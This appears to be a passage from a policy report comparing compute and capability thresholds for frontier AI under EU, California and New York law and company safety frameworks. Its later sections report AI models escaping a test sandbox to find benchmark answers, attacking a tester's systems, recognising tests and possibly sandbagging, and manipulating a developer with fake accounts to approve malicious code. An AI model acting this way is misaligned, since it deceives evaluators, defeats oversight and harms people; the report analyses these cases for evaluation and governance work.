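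Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is much quicker than rewriting the Act. By July 2026 it had not changed the number.

### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Legislature's summary, before starting to train a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group, which reported in June 2025. A later analysis for the Legislature described the bill that followed, SB 53, as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

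Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of these models must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

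Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, so a company covered by the compute threshold also writes a second set of thresholds itself.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with different definitions. The New York State Senate's text of the first version required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

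That version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and creates an office that can write detailed rules. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

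| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the number | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | The president | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model and incident reports; a safety framework for large companies | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
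| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |

Officials in both states will review the law every year, but they can only recommend a new number. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and New York's office a year later.

The state laws also face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

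### Working out a model's compute

The European Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Or it can work from the size of the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

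Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares this model with two larger ones trained on the same data.

| Parameters | Training compute | Above 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
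| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chip method should give about the same answer. The guidelines put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assume that training uses half of it. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would take about twelve weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

The formula works only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for any one token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Putting all trillion parameters into the formula would give 9 × 10^25, twenty times the real total.

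The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold of 10^25. The company has no duty to notify the Commission of an estimate below the threshold, so the Commission might never see it.

The developer also has to know which operations to include, and the general rule is to count all those that contribute to the model's abilities. Operations count equally regardless of precision, so using faster, less precise arithmetic does not reduce the total. Tests of the finished model and failed experiments that only informed the researchers do not count.

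A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, more than the threshold for a whole new model, without becoming its provider.

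### What weakens the proxy

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. At the slowest of those rates, a developer could reproduce it after t years with 10^26 / 3^t FLOP. The compute needed would fall to 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. At the fastest rate, the same tenfold drop would take less than seven months. After four years at the slowest rate, reproducing the ability would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below every threshold for high-risk models in these laws.

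The range is too wide for a legislator to plan around. But even the low end means that a compute threshold fixed in 2023 was missing some models by 2026 that it would have covered at the start.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems, now adds much of a model's reasoning skill. It follows pretraining on ordinary text, the long first stage that the formula describes. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that the EU's cutoff might miss this source of ability unless regulators read the Act's wording very broadly. The Commission read it broadly five months later, and California and New York name reinforcement learning in their statutes.

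That closes the gap in the count, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. If so, two models with the same total compute could have quite different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it between the two.

Distillation is harder to deal with because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "parent" picks up much of the parent's skill with little compute. The guidelines count the compute the parent uses to write private training data for the student, but not the compute used to train the parent.

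If the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's legal total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the EU threshold, although the model it learned from took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The New York State Senate's text of the first bill included models made by distillation, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the cutoff for them as $5 million in compute costs. The final definition has no such clause. It counts modifications to an earlier model, but training a new model on an earlier one's answers probably does not count as a modification.

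A user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each question, so that the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra compute. The laws on training compute have no threshold for the compute used to run a model.

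This loophole is narrower for dangerous uses that need a great deal of compute. Barnett points out that only people with large clusters can manage such uses, and governments may already be watching those clusters. This limit on the loophole weakens as chips improve.

### Should the number go up or down?

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu noted that the threshold had once covered only a handful of models and might cover hundreds within a few years.

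These critics mostly want a higher threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews, and Ansari reports that they recommended 10^26. Barnett argues for lowering the threshold, because one meant to prevent catastrophically dangerous models has to come down if developers can build them with less compute than before.

Both arguments are sound because they are about different goals. By the estimate Ansari cites, the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold about every twenty months. A regulator who wants to pick out the leading models must therefore keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability must keep lowering it, because that ability takes less compute to achieve each year.

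The AI Act tends to single out the leading models. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines state that this level is not fixed. A model could therefore lose its systemic-risk status as competitors overtake it, without becoming less capable.

This is defensible because, by the time many companies can build a model of that strength, restricting one of them does little, and people have had time to prepare for what it can do. That argument works well for gradual harms, such as more convincing fraud, but badly for something like help with a biological weapon, which becomes more dangerous as it becomes more widely available. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

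### The case for counting anyway

Ansari reports the researcher Sara Hooker's severe objection that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari still concludes, as Heim and Koessler did two years earlier, that compute thresholds are a useful first filter. In Ansari's view, the thresholds fail only as a complete system of regulation.

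Some errors that would be unacceptable in a ban are tolerable in a filter. In the EU, the provider of a harmless model above 10^25 has to do some paperwork and testing, but can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, and the EU's power to designate smaller models helps to correct it. California and New York have no process for contesting a classification and no power to designate smaller models, so their laws cover every model above 10^26 and none below it.

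The strongest argument for compute is still that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. In its review, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well. It could meet the third, but for now the developer supplies the figure.

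### Company size, users and moving thresholds

California and New York already combine compute with company size. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, and the $500 million test spares small firms the heavier duties. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and face only the lighter duties.

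Another flaw in the cost test in New York's first bill was that falling chip prices would have relaxed it every year without a vote. An H100 running at half its peak speed needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At two dollars an hour, that costs $112 million, just over the bill's $100 million threshold. At $1.50 an hour, training the same model would cost $84 million, and the bill would not cover it.

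Another option is to count users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission's research centre that proposes treating the number of people using a model as a sign of systemic risk. This measure suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as a bias that affects millions of decisions. It would miss a model that a few criminals use to attack a power grid. Regulators also would not know the number until after release.

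A relative threshold would move with the industry. For example, a law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be exempt. The rule would keep the list of regulated models short and would never need updating. But developers could not be sure in advance where the threshold would be, since it would depend on what competitors did and whether they disclosed it. Older models would also become exempt as the largest training runs grew, regardless of what those models could do.

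Capability tests avoid most of these problems but are slower and harder to carry out.

### The developer's own measurement

The compute laws most resemble the oil laws where a regulated firm does its own measuring. Ohio let refiners inspect their own oil. Iowa's deputies received the refinery's certificate before a shipment arrived but still had to run their own test. The compute laws are more like Ohio's. In his April 2026 survey of hardware controls, Ansari found that the American, European and British approaches all relied on the developers' own figures, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

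An inspector who doubted a refiner's certificate could open the barrel and test the oil, but nobody can tell from a finished AI model how many operations went into training it. A regulator with access to the model can count its parameters, but it also needs the company's records of its data and chips to calculate the number of operations.

Companies that rent out chips could help verify training compute, because they already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but the customers in that test were not trying to hide anything. A developer could also divide its work between several suppliers or use its own data centre. Meters inside the chips would be harder to avoid. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough machines.

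For now, the main deterrent is punishment. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and a large developer in California or New York risks a penalty for failing to publish what the law requires. That should discourage a company with a great deal to lose from lying outright, but it does less to stop one from making every doubtful choice in its own favour and arriving at a count of 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25.

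### When the counting rule changes

In June 1868, British officials left 100°F in the petroleum bill but changed the test cup, which let much more dangerous oil through. The European Commission could similarly change how training compute is counted while leaving the threshold at 10^25 operations. Changing the threshold takes a delegated act, but the list of what developers may leave out of the count is in guidelines that the Commission can revise on its own. According to the guidelines, the list "may change as technology evolves".

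The guidelines count the compute spent generating private training data, even data the developer discards, and this can determine whether a model is over the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 4 × 10^24 on generating private training data, of which it keeps the best tenth. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. If the guidelines counted only the compute for the data the developer kept, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24 and the model would be under it.

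Different counting rules also make the laws harder to compare, as different test cups did for American oil. California's statute counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention generating data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 for generating data would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26 under the European rules. In California, it could argue that the total was 9 × 10^25 and that the law did not apply.

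If the Commission closed the distillation gap by counting the parent model's training compute toward a distilled model's total, the totals for many small models would jump. The Commission could keep the threshold at 10^25 and regulate them all, or raise it so that the law still covered roughly the same models. Parliament adjusted its flash-point limit for the same reason in 1879, when it converted 100°F to 73°F.

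The better choice depends on the purpose of the threshold. Letheby had based 100°F on how hot stores and lamps got, so converting it to 73 discarded his reason. The EU's 10^25 threshold identified the leading models of its time, and a regulator could convert it and still serve that purpose. But if the Commission were counting the parent model's compute because distilled models had proved dangerous, raising the threshold to exempt them again would defeat the point of the change.

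Abel tested oil in both cups before Parliament chose a new limit. The Commission could likewise ask providers to report their training compute under both the old and new rules for a year, and see which models would move across the threshold before deciding where to set it.

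## 2023 to 2026: thresholds based on what AI models can do

The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies define the thresholds in words and use tests to judge whether a model has reached one. None of their frameworks gives a test score that is enough to decide this.

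### Thresholds in words

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, includes a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could lead such work.

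Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and compares a model's help with what people could do without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development.

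| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher level for new weapons | No threshold in the policy |
| Google | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help |

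These descriptions are much more closely tied to the harm than a count of training compute is, but they are also much harder to apply. An inspector could reject an oil that flashed at 70°F without judging how it would behave in a lamp. Someone applying Anthropic's threshold has to decide how much help is "significant", and two honest experts may disagree.

Adding a number to a threshold doesn't always make it easier to apply. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to reach it is to double the rate of progress. If a measure of capability normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, so the measure grows 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the rate must be double both what it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much.

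Suppose human researchers are running out of ideas and would manage only a threefold gain this year, but AI tools keep the gain at ninefold, the same as before. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

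OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by choosing dangers it can test for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a danger as risk-relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A threshold that nobody can measure would be little use for deciding when to add safeguards. But a danger can be hard to measure and still be likely, so OpenAI also keeps a list of less understood risks for research.

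### Why Anthropic stopped fixing the test in advance

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified more of the procedure. It relied on tests chosen in advance, set aside 1 per cent of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability), and required a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. The company dropped all three requirements in October 2024. It said that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand, and that researchers did not know enough to say how large the buffer should be.

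Since then the company has asked its staff to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model is far enough from the threshold. North Dakota's legislators instead fixed the test procedure in their 1897 oil law, down to the thickness of the taper. Fixed procedures become outdated, and hacking tests become outdated much faster than oil cups did. But an outsider could use North Dakota's law to check whether an inspector had done the test properly. Without a test named in advance, an outsider can only judge whether the company's argument is convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

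A model can also now cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without the company being bound to apply everything it recommends for models at that level. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that may be right.

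Google sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level. When a model reaches it, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far away and the risk remains acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the test turned out to be too easy, but the people who move the threshold already know the result and work for the company that wants to release the model.

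### From a hacking score to a decision

OpenAI's treatment of hacking shows how a company uses a written threshold to make a decision. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A computer can check the flag, so scoring takes little effort and requires no judgement.

GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on such an exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it began planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High threshold, before any model had clearly crossed it.

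OpenAI later rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Then, on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

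A capture-the-flag score is weak evidence of what a model could do in a real attack, because somebody has planted the flaw and the model knows there is a way in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also runs a more realistic test, in which a model has to carry out a many-step attack on a simulated computer network. But as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, the networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that does well on this test could still fail against a well-defended bank.

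OpenAI therefore combined its test results with expert opinion. It gave no scores in the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how strong the evidence was. However, its precautions were burdensome enough to suggest that it took the result seriously. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and set up monitors to interrupt risky actions, including during training. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

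The phrase "cannot rule out" means that a company must treat a model as dangerous until it has evidence that the model is safe. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra could break into many well-protected systems, it would have had to let the model try, or find out from an actual attack. The drawback is that a company may restrict a model that would have been safe. OpenAI's own leaders make that judgement, and a Safety Advisory Group drawn from among them recommends safeguards.

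### What changes a score

The same model can get very different scores depending on how people test it, much as one oil gave different readings in open and closed cups. AI tests can vary in more ways, and testers have no agreed standard method like the one American laboratories adopted for oil in 1918.

Elicitation has a large effect on test results. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, use up to 100 million tokens of text on an attack. The model's results improved as the budget rose and were still improving at the limit. A score from such a test therefore applies only to the budget used, and a criminal group or a government could afford more than the testers spent.

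Google warns that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, than Google does when testing it. Anthropic aims to match the effort it expects from attackers. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organization METR, lists only seven companies whose policies cover elicitation, out of at least twelve that have a policy.

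A model's capabilities also depend on the tools it can use. A model that can run programs and read their error messages can correct its own mistakes, unlike one that only answers questions in a chat window. Testers who use only the chat window will therefore underestimate the danger from attackers who use the tools.

Multiple attempts can turn a low score into a high one. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

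1 − 0.95^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of them would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. In practice they are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. Whether extra attempts should count also depends on the danger. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't. Someone following instructions for a biological weapon may not know which of ten sets is correct, and each attempt takes time and materials. So the success rate on a single attempt may be the better measure for biology, and the best of many attempts for hacking.

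Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. A model that completes nine steps of every ten-step attack but always fails at the last scores 90 per cent with partial credit, and zero if only completed attacks count. The zero is correct for a model working alone, but the 90 per cent is a better warning of what it could do with a human expert to finish the job.

Test questions can also end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40 of the 100 questions on a test. If it also memorized the answers to a random fifth of the questions during training, it will answer about 12 of the 60 it could not solve, for a score of about 52. The inflated score makes the model look better than it is on a product leaderboard and more dangerous than it is on a safety test, which leads to unnecessary precautions. Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous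 than it is, which is a more serious error because it can let a dangerous model through.

Even a well-run test has some random error. If a model solves 50 of 100 independent tasks, its score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the result doesn't show that the model is below a threshold of 55 per cent.

### Models that look for the answers

In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test sandbox and looked online for a benchmark's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The sandbox was an isolated environment meant to keep the model off the open internet. A score obtained by looking up the answers cannot measure how well a model solves the problems.

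AISI had a similar case in one of its hacking tests, which someone had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing.

When a model cheats on a hacking test, its score may be worthless, but how it cheated may be good evidence of danger. A model that breaks out of its sandbox has shown that it can attack a real system that was not an intended target. Testers would miss this if they recorded only the final score, so they also need to read what the model did.

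AISI uses an automatic monitor to search this large volume of text. The institute checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand. It warned that the monitor could still miss some cases, so it treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

### When the test becomes too easy

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. A test used for a safety threshold then stops distinguishing between models when this matters most, because the models that saturate it are the ones most likely to be dangerous.

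Most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than the dangerous act, so a low score is very informative. A model that cannot exploit a simple planted flaw can hardly break into a power station. A high score shows only that the test can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Oil testers in India had a similar problem when samples were so warm that they flashed on the first try. They could cool the next sample and start again, but AI testers have to design a harder test.

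In early 2026, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations, which therefore no longer provided "useful evidence for ruling out" the next level of autonomy. The LessWrong essay *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* quotes the passage.

According to a reader's comment on the essay, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic then interviewed the five again but not the eleven, and decided that the model had not reached the threshold.

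Asking people who use the model every day is reasonable when the tests have stopped working, and these users may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But sixteen people is a small sample, they work for the company, and questioning only those who saw a danger could only reduce the number who did. If Anthropic wanted to check for misunderstandings, it should also have questioned some of the eleven who had not seen one.

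Another response is to assume that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated a launch as High in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that the models could help a novice cause severe harm. This works well while the safeguards for the next level are practical. It is much harder if the next level requires a company to stop development, because the company then has a strong reason to demand better evidence.

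AISI has responded by building harder and harder hacking tests since 2023. The institute expects undefended simulated networks to stop distinguishing between the best models, so the next tests will need active defenders. A harder test lets testers rule out danger again, but only until models catch up. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's jump from 27 to 76 per cent took three months, so testers may have to start building the next test before the current one looks too easy.

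### Models that recognize a test

Some AI models can behave differently when someone tests them, which kerosene could not do. A refiner could send the inspector a better barrel, but the oil in it flashed at the same temperature whether an inspector or a householder heated it.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test and turned them down on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

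AI models can often tell when they are being tested. This is a particular problem for alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive a user to finish a task.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat the test, but an AI model can learn from its training what tests look like without its developer intending any cheating. A model that recognizes a test isn't necessarily cheating, since it may behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

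Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own behaviour tests. A judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test, and that this had shaped a real choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

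That missing estimate could change what a good result means. Suppose testers see a model misbehave in 1 per cent of runs, and it suspects it is being tested in 95 per cent of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, the true rate is 1 per cent. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, all the misbehaviour came from the other 5 per cent of runs, where the rate was 20 per cent. Testers can't tell which is true from the test result alone.

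A real disagreement of this kind followed one of AISI's tests. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they were better trained or had detected that they were being tested. If training improved them, users should see the same improvement, but if the models were only reacting to the test, users may not.

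Capability tests could also become unreliable if models recognize them. A model that knew a high score would bring restrictions could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses sandbagging and lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Google has made the underlying ability a separate threshold. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then regularly assesses the risk. This precaution is useful because it helps the company judge when to start distrusting its other tests, although a model good at hiding its abilities might also hide this one.

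One remedy is to monitor what models do in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's cars were tested on the road. A few drives were enough to expose Volkswagen because a car produces exhaust on every journey. A model may have an opportunity to do serious harm only once in millions of conversations, and finding the problem this way could mean letting the harm happen. Several of the properties that make monitoring possible also appear to be weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Testers can also make their tests more realistic, or find ways to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and compare its behaviour with and without that suspicion.

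### Kimi K3.1 Pro: when does a lower score mean less danger?

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the parameter files that anyone could then download, copy and alter. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, the company reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing material about them from its training data.

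Moonshot tested the effect with an in-house benchmark of real software flaws, and Constantin gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and gave both models the same test. The released model failed about twice as many tasks, which is good evidence that removing the material lowered its score. But it could still do nine-tenths of what the uncut version could, and well over twice as much as its predecessor, Kimi K3. An attacker who switched from Kimi K3 would still gain a great deal.

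Lowering the score reduces the danger only if attackers cannot easily restore the ability. Because the weights are public, someone with enough computing power could train the model further on the missing material. A model that can search the internet may also look up part of what Moonshot left out. Removing knowledge is still probably more effective than training a model to refuse harmful requests, because refusal training leaves the ability in place and attackers only have to get around the refusals.

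Attackers may also be able to use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released Kimi, so the cuts did not keep that level of hacking skill away from people who download open models. Moonshot did achieve its stated aim of keeping the uncut version, which scored 90.5 per cent, out of circulation. If the last tenth of the tasks involved the most damaging attacks, withholding that version could matter more than the small change in the score suggests.

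A threshold could have made the cut look more important than it was. If a law had required extra safeguards for models scoring 85 per cent or more on this benchmark, the uncut model would have needed them and the released one would not, although the two had mostly the same abilities. A developer could also lower a model's score to 81 per cent by removing only material that resembled the test questions, which would improve safety much less. Moonshot is not known to have done this, but testing both versions on tasks that Moonshot had not seen would help to rule it out.

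Kerosene refiners had fewer ways than AI developers to improve a test result without making the product safer. Raising an oil's flash point by much generally meant removing naphtha, which also reduced the vapour in the lamp. A hacking benchmark is less closely tied to the danger because it tests only a few of the things an attacker might want to do.

### Stating the tolerable risk

Instead of describing a dangerous ability, a company or regulator could state how much risk it will accept, for example a certain number of expected deaths a year. An estimate for attacks with biological weapons might look like this:

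added deaths per year = A × (s₁ − s₀) × D

A is the number of groups that try each year, s₁ is each group's chance of success with the model, s₀ is its chance without the model, and D is the number of deaths in a successful attack. For illustration, suppose ten groups try each year, the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year.

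The great advantage of a risk threshold is that it measures what people care about. It accounts for safeguards, so if they prevented nine-tenths of the added harm, the estimate would fall to 20 deaths. The threshold also stays the same when the test changes. If better elicitation doubles every model's score, the company has to update its estimate of s₁ but has no reason to change the number of deaths it will accept.

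A limit on risk would also make trade-offs easier to see. Boverton Redwood defended Britain's 73°F flash-point limit while admitting that a higher one would prevent accidents. A limit on risk would have required him or the Home Office to say how many deaths were acceptable in return for cheap oil.

Nobody knows the inputs well. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100, and the deaths per attack anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000, the estimate in the example ranges from 2 deaths a year to 20,000. Lamp accidents, by contrast, happened often enough to count. A company that wanted to release its model could choose assumptions that give a low estimate without lying, and a regulator would have trouble proving it wrong.

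Someone also has to choose the limit, and most of the people who bear the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. In its safety framework, Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A critique of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

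Comparisons between companies can hide the total risk. Google may take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little danger. That reasoning is correct for each release, but if every company uses it, the total risk can stay high even though no single release seems to add much. Anthropic allows the same argument but requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to approve a risk report that depends heavily on it.

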